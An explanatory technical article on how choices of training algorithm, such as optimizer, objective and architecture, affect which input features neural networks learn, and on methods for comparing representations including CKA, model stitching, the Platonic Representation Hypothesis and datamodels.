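# How the choice of training algorithm shapes the features a neural network learns

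## Training algorithms, features and what counts as a systematic difference

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training uses examples to set the weights. Engineers choose how to build the network, what score training should improve, how each step changes the weights, and whether to alter the examples during training. These choices affect how fast the network learns and how accurate it becomes. They also affect which properties of the input the network uses, and therefore which inputs it gets wrong.

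Two networks can have such differences even when they are equally accurate. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared two image classifiers that both reach 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt slides small filters across the image, while the Vision Transformer relates patches from anywhere in the image to one another. They tested both on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The transformer named the shape more often than ConvNeXt did, though both went by texture in a large share of cases.

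Those two networks differ in both architecture and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. A smaller experiment changes only the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and its settings. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) took images of handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to each, in a position that identified the digit. Either the digit or the pixel was enough to get the label right. They trained the same small network on these images with two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the newer Muon, then tested it on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed. At the end of training, the SGD network relied mostly on the digit and the Muon network mostly on the pixel.

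### The terms

A learning algorithm here means the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a trained model: architecture, objective, optimizer, augmentation and settings. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally or uses to produce its output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, write a feature as a function *f*, whose value for an input *I* is *f(I)*. A layer's representation of the input is its vector of activations, φ(*I*). A network may represent a feature without using it, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

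A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they already judged cancerous.

A failure mode is a recurring kind of error on an identifiable kind of input. For example, a model that decides whether one sentence implies another may answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It would then conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

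Seed variance is the difference between models from the same algorithm that comes only from random initialization and data order. (The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator.)

Research in this area often examines data augmentation, the pretraining objective and the optimizer. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as cropped or recoloured photographs. The pretraining objective is the score that a first, broad stage of training improves, such as success at predicting the next word of a text or matching a picture to its caption. The optimizer computes each change to the weights from the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error falls fastest. Studies most often compare the optimizers SGD, Adam and Muon. Engineers usually choose among them for speed, but Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively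 Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice also changes the qualitative properties of the solution, and that researchers should design optimizers with those properties in mind.

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and it may answer a question with a page of loosely related facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers turn such a model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. For mathematics or programming, a program can check the answer and supply the reward directly.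 RLHF belongs to a wider family of methods called preference optimization, which train a model to favour preferred responses, and some of which don't use a separate reward model. In all these comparisons, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study.

### Why the training data leave the solution open

Datasets rarely allow only one good solution, so the choice of training algorithm can affect which solution a network learns, as well as the time and computation needed to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about equally good results on held-out data from the training distribution. In their notation, *F* is the set of functions the network can express, and *F\** is the subset whose expected error is close to the minimum. Testing on more data from the same distribution confirms that a model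 belongs to *F\** but doesn't show which member of *F\** the procedure has returned.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an epidemic model that has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection *D*. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 per day with *D* = 5 days and β = 0.4 with *D* = 10 both give growth of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But each infected person initially infects β*D* = 2.5 others in the first case and 4 in the second, so the standard equations give a peak of about 23% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 40% in the second. Pairs further apart can give peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returns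 a different pair depending on where it starts its search.

The starting point also matters for a neural network, which has millions of unknowns or more. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A network's ImageNet score did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted images. *Predicting is not Understanding (2022)* explains more generally that training minimizes error on one kind of data, which leaves performance on other kinds undetermined.

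Some failures on new data are of a different kind. In the skin-cancer case, the ink carried real information about the doctors' judgment, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Changing the optimizer or the seed should do little to fix it if the new model fits the data equally well. Algorithms can differ most in the features they learn when the data support several cues about equally.

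### Which feature a network picks

Part of the selection within *F\** is random and depends on the seed, but part is systematic. The clearest early evidence for the systematic part comes from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), in which Hermann and Lampinen built datasets where they controlled exactly how well each feature predicted the label.

Their images showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. They first tested how well each feature could be recovered from an untrained network, using a decoder, a simple linear classifier trained to predict a feature from a frozen network's activations. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two features determined the label equally well. For example, every triangle was red. After training, one feature of the pair was always much easier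 to decode than the other. Colour was easier than shape, and shape was easier than texture, as in the untrained networks. In some layers the feature that was harder to decode had become harder to decode than it was before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same in both architectures they tried, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

A second experiment tested whether networks rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is more reliable. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or (a comparison of whether two digits differ). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the reliability of the easy one. To measure how much the networks used each feature, rather than whether they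 merely represented it, they tested each network on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature.

So a network can come to rely on the less predictive of two features in its data, which is good evidence that ease of extraction matters. There is less support for the more specific claim that a feature's decodability before training predicts whether the network will favor it. That claim rests on a few artificial features, and a matching order among three visual ones is not a strong test. Later theory supports the general role of ease, but shows that it depends on the type of network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning (2023)* derives a bias toward easily available features for a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, and finds no such bias in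 a linear network. For two-layer networks trained with SGD, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model (2026)* proves that the easier the spurious feature is, the later the real one emerges.

A bias creates a difference between algorithms only if it changes with the algorithm, and sometimes it does. Lampinen and colleagues trained each network to report colour, shape and texture together. In convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers), colour accounted for most of the variation in the representation. In ResNets, which have such links, shape accounted for most of it, even though the networks still learned colour fastest. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, however, both architectures represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

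### Four conditions for blaming the algorithm

A difference between two models may come from the algorithm, but also from the data, the seed or the fact that one model is simply better. To attribute it to the algorithm, a study should meet four conditions:

1. Both algorithms receive the same data.
2. The comparison covers several seeds for each algorithm.
3. The models perform about equally well on data like the training data.
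4. An intervention shows that the feature affects the output.

Comparisons of training algorithms should use the same data, and popular ones often don't. Vishniakov and colleagues also compared their ImageNet classifiers with models trained by CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. The CLIP models relied on texture less often, but they had learned from a different and much larger collection of images. Vishniakov and colleagues name the more diverse data as the likely reason CLIP models make fewer mistakes relative to their overall accuracy. Augmentation is a borderline case because it changes what the network sees, but it counts as part of the algorithm if it is a fixed rule applied to the same dataset. RL is harder to fit into a same-data comparison because the model writes its own training text during training.

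The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between them, and that variation can be large on unusual inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences where subject and object had swapped places. With that much variation, someone who trained only one model with each of two algorithms could easily mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between the algorithms. Results seem to vary even more when the features are harder to learn. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly two networks arrange the same images internally,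 and found a correlation of 0.62 between networks trained on shape but only 0.41 between networks trained on texture.

Part of the measured spread between runs also comes from using a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions (2023)* reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the standard deviation on the test set was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation due to real differences between runs was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08.

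Matching the networks' performance ensures that they don't differ merely because one is weaker or half-trained, which would lead to more errors of most kinds. Performance has to be matched on data like the training data, because a gap on other data may be the effect under study. "No significant difference" is a weak standard for a match, so it is better to state how large a gap still counts as one.

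Intervention is the condition that studies of internal features most often need but lack. A decoder can show that information is present in a network, but not how much the network relies on it. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues could decode both cues from the last hidden layer of both networks throughout training, so decoding alone would have been misleading. Only the images with conflicting cues revealed that the two networks weighted the cues differently. Researchers can also intervene on activations instead of the input. In one of their networks, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the representation along the direction that separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it. The network's answer about that feature flipped, while its answer about another feature stayed the same. A distinguishing transformation is an input change that alters the predictions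 of models trained with one algorithm but hardly affects the predictions of models trained with another.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, come close to meeting all four. They trained networks to forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 stocks would fluctuate the next day, using four architectures, three optimizers and 13 seeds for each combination. For optimizers *A* and *B*, let *W* be the average distance between the predictions of two runs with the same optimizer, and *C* the average distance between a run with *A* and a run with *B*. Their ratio is

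*R* = *C* / ((*W*<sub>A</sub> + *W*<sub>B</sub>) / 2),

and a value above 1 means that switching the optimizer moves the predictions further than rerunning the training does. For the simplest architecture, with Adam and Muon, *C* was 0.0539 against within-optimizer distances of 0.0400 and 0.0119, which gives *R* = 2.08. For the Transformer it was only 1.13. The researchers then repeated the comparison with identical starting weights and an identical order of examples. In eleven of twelve pairings the optimizers diverged 1.3 to 7.8 times further than repeated runs of either one.

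Cortesi and colleagues also checked whether the configurations performed equally well. Of 66 pairs, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in error, but only 31 passed a stricter test of whether their normalized errors, all near 0.58, were within 0.005 of each other. As an intervention, they set the fluctuation on one past day to a chosen value, held all other days at their average, and traced how the forecast responded. The response curves differed between optimizers, but these differences can't be attributed to the update rules alone, because the learning rate and weight decay were tuned separately for each optimizer, as is good practice.

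## Measuring how alike two trained networks are

The stock-price experiment compared networks by their predictions. Predictions show only the differences that the test inputs bring out, so researchers also compare the representations inside the networks. They can't do this by matching neuron 1 in one network with neuron 1 in the other, because neurons are numbered arbitrarily.

### Why neurons don't match up

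If a neuron that responds to fur swaps places with one that responds to wheels in the same hidden layer, and each keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! such orderings, and training arrives at one of them by chance. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that feeding one network's activations straight into another fails even when the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

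Features can also be spread across neurons. Suppose a layer passes its activations *X* to the next layer through the weights *W*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with *A*<sup>−1</sup>*W* leaves the product *XW* unchanged. One network may therefore hold in a single neuron what another holds in a weighted mix of hundreds. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attempt to match groups of neurons instead of single ones. Two groups, one from each network, matched if linear combinations of the neurons in each could reproduce the activity of the other. In intermediate layers, the only matching groups found were very small.

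### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose, avoids matching neurons altogether. It compares how the two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Let *X* be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean, and let *Y* be the same for the second network. The matrix *XX*<sup>T</sup> then holds the dot product between every pair of inputs, a measure of how similar the first network makes them. Linear CKA measures how closely *XX*<sup>T</sup> and *YY*<sup>T</sup> agree:

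CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖<sub>F</sub><sup>2</sup> / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖<sub>F</sub> ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖<sub>F</sub>),

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

A small invented case shows what it does. Four networks, each with two neurons, process four pictures:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
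|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| dog | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) |
| car | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

Network B is A with its neurons swapped. The numerator is 8 and each norm in the denominator is √8, so CKA between A and B is exactly 1. Network C carries the same information as A, but its first neuron responds ten times as strongly. The numerator is now 20² + 2² = 404 and the denominator is √8 × √40,004 ≈ 565.7, so CKA between A and C is 0.71. Network D is C with its second neuron silenced, so CKA between C and D is 0.99995 even though D can't distinguish a car from a truck.

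These results follow from the score's invariances. CKA is invariant to rotating, reflecting or reordering the neurons and to rescaling the whole layer, but it changes when one direction is stretched more than another. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. They prove that a score invariant to every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and convolutional networks often have layers that wide. They also argue that scale matters to training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

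As a sanity check, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different initial weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an older method that finds the most strongly correlated directions in two datasets, and the best of several scores based on it was correct 15.1% of the time. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, where every score was reasonably accurate.

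CKA can also detect differences between architectures. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on three tasks. Both CKA and a CCA-based score grouped the networks by architecture.

### What a similarity score can miss

Networks C and D are an extreme case of a general weakness of linear CKA. It weights each direction in the representation by how much the activations vary along it, so a direction with little variance barely affects the score, even if the network depends on it heavily.

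Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how sensitive CKA distance is to removing information from BERT's last layer. They deleted principal components of the layer's activations (directions ranked by variance), starting with the lowest-variance ones. They then compared the CKA distance between the original and reduced activations with the distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds. They had to delete 97% of the components before the first distance exceeded the second. By then, a decoder's accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

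A score can also fail by reacting to differences that hardly matter. Ding and colleagues tested a projection-weighted version of CCA on pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seeds. It rated layer 7 of one model as less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any other layer of its own network. However, the same score was more sensitive than CKA to deleted components. It crossed its threshold after about 55% of them were deleted, when accuracy had fallen only to 75%.

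To compare the scores more systematically, Ding and colleagues tested whether a larger distance between two representations goes with a larger difference in what the networks can do. They ranked pairs of representations by each and correlated the rankings, using 30,480 examples in all. An old measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, did consistently well. It is the distance that remains after one representation is rotated as close as possible to the other. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark of such measures, includes a variant that only allows the neurons to be reordered, so a rotation counts as a difference.

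Some of the tests measured accuracy on unusual inputs, where models trained with different algorithms are most likely to differ. The distances, computed on ordinary inputs, sometimes predicted those differences, but on one set of models no measure did significantly better than chance. A high CKA score is therefore weak evidence that networks trained with two different algorithms rely on the same features. The feature that causes a rare failure may account for a tiny share of the variance in activations across the sampled inputs.

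The choice of inputs also affects the scores. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA gave stable values with 10,000 images. A version of CKA that emphasizes small distances varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images, because it depends more on the details of particular images.

A single similarity score doesn't show which features differ between two networks. Crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary of features from two models, and datamodels, which estimate how each training example affects a model's output, give more specific comparisons.

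### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can make use of another's representation. Researchers take the early layers of network *B*, add one small trainable layer, and attach the late layers of network *A*. They freeze both original networks and train only the connecting layer, which is usually linear. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the stitched network's loss minus the loss of *A* on its own:

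penalty = min<sub>*s*</sub> *L*(*A*<sub>>ℓ</sub> ∘ *s* ∘ *B*<sub>≤ℓ</sub>) − *L*(*A*),

where *s* is the connecting layer, *L* the loss (or error rate), and ℓ the layer at which the networks join. A penalty near zero means that the late layers of *A* can get what they need from *B*.

A stitching penalty of 3% means that accuracy falls by three points after the swap, whereas the difference between CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9 has no such meaning. Stitching also ignores useless activity. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers CKA, but the connecting layer can discard the noise. And the penalty can be negative, which would show that *B* has the better early layers.

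Bansal and colleagues used the method to compare training objectives in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The supervised networks learned from labels throughout, while the self-supervised networks learned their representation from unlabelled images and used labels only for the final linear classifier. Stitching the two kinds together produced a penalty of at most about 5% at every layer. In a smaller, similar experiment, the penalty never exceeded 3%, although CKA between the same layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Replacing the early layers with those of an untrained network caused a large penalty, especially when many layers were replaced, so the connecting layer alone doesn't explain the low penalties between trained networks.

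Bansal and colleagues also attached early layers trained on 25,000 images to late layers from a network trained on 10,000. The combined network was more accurate than the one trained on 10,000. They concluded that good networks tend to learn similar representations, mainly in the early layers, and that training details affect the later layers more.

Later work gives reason to doubt that a low penalty shows similarity. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers from very different depths of small ResNets. They still got high accuracy when they fed the output of a later layer in the first network into an earlier point in the second. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other input that happens to produce the right answers, rather than recreating the representation the second network normally receives.

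*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) supports that suspicion. A connecting layer trained only to get the task right can produce activations far outside the range the receiving network normally encounters. The test can then rate a layer as more similar to a different layer than to itself. The paper recommends training the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that this is too strict, because it penalizes mismatches in directions that the later layers ignore. As a compromise, it proposes training the stitched network to imitate the receiving network's activations at every layer from the join to the last hidden one.

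A more basic limit of stitching is that it may not show which features a network uses. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, both networks represented both cues but relied on different ones. A linear connecting layer could pass on either cue, so the two networks would probably stitch well and still give different answers when the cues conflict.

### Do capable networks converge?

Bansal and colleagues found similar representations under different training objectives. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as models improve, networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are like those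 shadows, and the shared representation would reflect the reality that produces them. If the hypothesis holds, the choice of algorithm should affect features less as models become more capable.

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the *k* closest other inputs in each of two models' representations and computed the fraction that the two lists share. They compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data, and grouped them by how many of a set of visual tasks each did well. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

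They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, and checking whether both placed the same items close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. More closely aligned language models also did better at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, matched the language models best, but its alignment fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. So further training on a narrower task can make a model less similar to others.

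Huh and colleagues propose three mechanisms that might drive convergence. First, as a network is trained on more tasks, fewer representations can serve all of them. In the terms of D'Amour and colleagues, the set *F\** of nearly optimal solutions shrinks. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation and to find it. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen with size.

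They also prove convergence in an idealized world. The proof concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product between the representations of observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would produce. Suppose that each event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, and both learners arrive at the same dot products. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the assumption fails in practice. Huh and colleagues tested this too, and found that alignment increased as captions became more detailed. They also expect no convergence between systems built for narrow purposes,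 which can succeed with shortcuts.

The measured agreement between vision and language models was modest, with a highest score of 0.16 out of a possible 1. With *k* = 10, this means that on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Chance would give a score of about 0.01 for the 1,024 items tested, so the models clearly share some structure.

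#### How much of the trend comes from size

Larger models can also look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

With many neurons and few inputs, even unrelated representations have a high CKA score. For two layers of independent random noise with *n* inputs and *d* neurons each, CKA is roughly *d* / (*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for 8,192. The expected neighbour overlap for unrelated representations is *k* / (*n* − 1), whatever the number of neurons.

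The other effect comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score is larger by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one model's activations in place, randomly reassign the other's to the wrong inputs, and recompute the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this 200 times shows what scores unrelated representations would get. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

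max( (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

For example, a raw CKA of 0.92 looks impressive, but if τ is 0.90 the calibrated score is only 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 204 pairs. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and they saw no systematic rise in calibrated CKA with model size. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had already seen only a very weak trend with CKA.

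After calibration, networks still agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances, they found no alignment after calibration. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only to shared neighbourhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank criteria of similarity from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis claims that networks agree by the strongest criteria, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is among the weakest.

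The weaker trend seems real. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also finds it in newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. Alignment between a vision model and a language model is still far weaker than alignment between two models of the same kind.

Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't show that the features they share are the right ones. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claims that representations are alike, that they are becoming more alike, and that they represent the world accurately. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the Platonic hypothesis risks treating spurious correlations as genuine representation. If every network trained on the skin-cancer classifier's photographs learned to look for surgical ink, their representations would be more alike but no more reliable.

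The convergence results are limited evidence about how the choice of algorithm affects features. The 78 vision models differed in several respects at once, so their growing similarity doesn't isolate the effect of the objective or the optimizer. Neighbour overlap is also an average over ordinary pictures, so two models could score highly and still respond differently to the few inputs where a spurious feature conflicts with a real one.

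### Alignment and accuracy can come apart

Huh and colleagues found that more accurate models were more aligned, but this doesn't hold in general. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) studied the link between accuracy and alignment in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A "teacher" produces the data by multiplying each input by fixed weights and adding random noise. Two identical linear networks, each with one hidden layer, learn from separate samples of this data. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions.

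Umar and Laio derive the correlation ρ between what the two hidden layers learn:

- for α > 1, ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1));
- for α < 1, ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)).

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the correlation is 0.36 when there are half as many examples as dimensions, zero when the numbers are equal, and 0.83 when there are twice as many examples. The correlation is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough degrees of freedom to fit every training example exactly. It therefore also fits the noise, which differs between the two samples. The derivation assumes that the two samples vary along the same principal directions, but simulations that did not rely on exact solutions agreed with the formula.

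Above the threshold, networks trained at different signal-to-noise ratios had the same error on new data but different degrees of alignment. With very few examples, a higher ratio gave better alignment but a larger error. Alignment and error don't match partly because the error is measured in absolute terms. The results fit a set-up in which the noise stays fixed and the signal grows. A stronger signal then makes the networks more alike, but with plenty of examples the absolute error depends only on the noise. With very few examples, the networks miss most of the signal, so a larger signal leaves a larger error. Measuring error relative to the size of the signal would make the better-aligned networks look better.

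Another comparison doesn't depend on this choice. Umar and Laio trained a linear network and a nonlinear one on the same data. The linear network predicted better over almost the whole range, as expected with a linear teacher. But which inputs were neighbours in the nonlinear network's hidden layer was a better guide to neighbours in the linear network's hidden layer than the reverse. This is probably because a linear network trained from small initial weights compresses its hidden layer to essentially one direction, which is all this task requires, while the nonlinear network keeps more information than it needs.

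The pattern also appeared in image classifiers. Umar and Laio trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, with some of the labels replaced by random ones. More random labels led to less alignment, and alignment again dipped near the interpolation threshold.

Models matched on accuracy, as a fair comparison of algorithms requires, can therefore still have different representations. A low alignment score between models from two algorithms may be due to noisy labels or a sample size near the threshold, rather than to the algorithms favouring different features, because either would lower the score even between two runs of the same algorithm. Only a comparison with such repeated runs, trained on the same amount of equally noisy data, can separate these explanations.

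### Recognising the training method from the network

If training algorithms leave systematic traces in networks, it should be possible to tell which algorithm trained a given network. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1,056 networks. The researchers wanted to find out which measurements of a brain could show how it learns, and artificial networks let them check their answers.

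Nayebi and colleagues used four learning rules. SGD with momentum and Adam both compute the gradient by backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment passes it back through random weights instead, and information alignment uses separate feedback weights, which are also trained. They trained networks with ten architectures on four tasks, three with images and one with sounds. For each rule, they also varied the batch size, the initial weights and the order of the data.

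At up to 21 points during training, they recorded summary statistics of each layer, such as the mean, variance and median of its weights and activations. They also recorded how strongly each layer's output responded to changes in its input. They then trained ordinary classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics, and tested them on the quarter of the networks they had held back. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), hardly ever confused one rule with another.

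Differences in task performance can't fully explain this success. The classifiers easily separated SGD with momentum from information alignment, even though ResNets trained with the two rules reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. The classifiers also didn't need to be trained on near-copies of the test networks. When Nayebi and colleagues held back every network of one architecture, or every network with one combination of batch size and data order, the random forest did only slightly worse. It generalized less well to a new kind of task, particularly from supervised to self-supervised training.

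The most common mistake was to confuse Adam with momentum SGD. These are the two rules engineers choose between, and the other two differ from them more fundamentally, in how the error travels back through the network. The near-perfect separation of the four rules therefore overstates how easy it is to detect an ordinary choice of optimizer.

The classifiers' main input also covered the whole course of training, not just the finished network. A classifier that learned from one third of training did worse when tested on another third. Averaging each statistic over training hurt a linear classifier, but it hurt the random forest much less when the forest had the weights. Some of the information is therefore in the statistics' average values, but these tests don't establish how well the final weights alone would reveal the rule.

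Recognising which algorithm trained a network is also easier than finding a difference in what the network has learned. The most informative single statistic for the random forest was the median of a layer's weights. An optimizer can shift that median without changing which properties of the input the network uses, just as reordering the neurons changes the weight matrix but not the predictions.

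## Comparing algorithms by the training examples they rely on

*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares the training examples that each algorithm's models rely on, to look for differences that affect the models' predictions. Suppose one classifier recognises cats by their fur and another by their shape. Given a picture of a cat in an unusual pose, the fur-based classifier should depend mostly on training pictures with similar fur, and the shape-based one on pictures with a similar pose. Researchers can look for training examples that matter to only one algorithm, then work out what those examples have in common, without having to suspect fur or shape beforehand.

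### Distinguishing transformations

The method aims to find a distinguishing transformation, an input change that moves the predictions of one algorithm's models but hardly affects the other's. Let *L*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *c*) measure how strongly a model trained with algorithm 1 favours class *c* for input *x*, and let *L*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *c*) be the same for algorithm 2, trained on the same dataset. A change *F* to the input is an (ε, δ)-distinguishing transformation if, for some class *c*,

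E[*L*<sub>1</sub>(*F*(*x*), *c*) − *L*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *c*)] ≥ ε and E[*L*<sub>2</sub>(*F*(*x*), *c*) − *L*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *c*)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over inputs and over repeated training runs, and ε should be well above δ. For example, if drawing a spider web over pictures raises one algorithm's confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points and the other's by 1, the web qualifies with ε = 11 and δ = 1.

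The definition alone is too permissive because it would admit adversarial examples, which are changes too small to see, optimized to fool one kind of model, and which explain nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore also require that the feature occurs naturally in the data and makes sense to a person. No computer can search all possible image changes for those that meet these requirements, so the researchers start from the training data.

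### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the tool that ModelDiff uses to measure reliance on training examples. Take one algorithm and one test picture *x*. Train a network on a random half of the training set and record its margin on *x*, which is how far it favours the correct class over the others. Repeat this thousands of times with different halves, then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which examples the network trained on:

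E[*f*(*x*, *S*′)] ≈ θ<sub>*x*</sub> · **1**<sub>*S*′</sub>.

Here *S*′ is the training subset, *f*(*x*, *S*′) is the margin, and **1**<sub>*S*′</sub> is a list with a 1 for every training example in the subset and a 0 for every other. The vector θ<sub>*x*</sub> is the datamodel for *x*. Its *i*-th entry estimates how much the margin rises when training example *i* is present. The regression also penalizes the sum of the entries' absolute values, which pushes most entries to zero.

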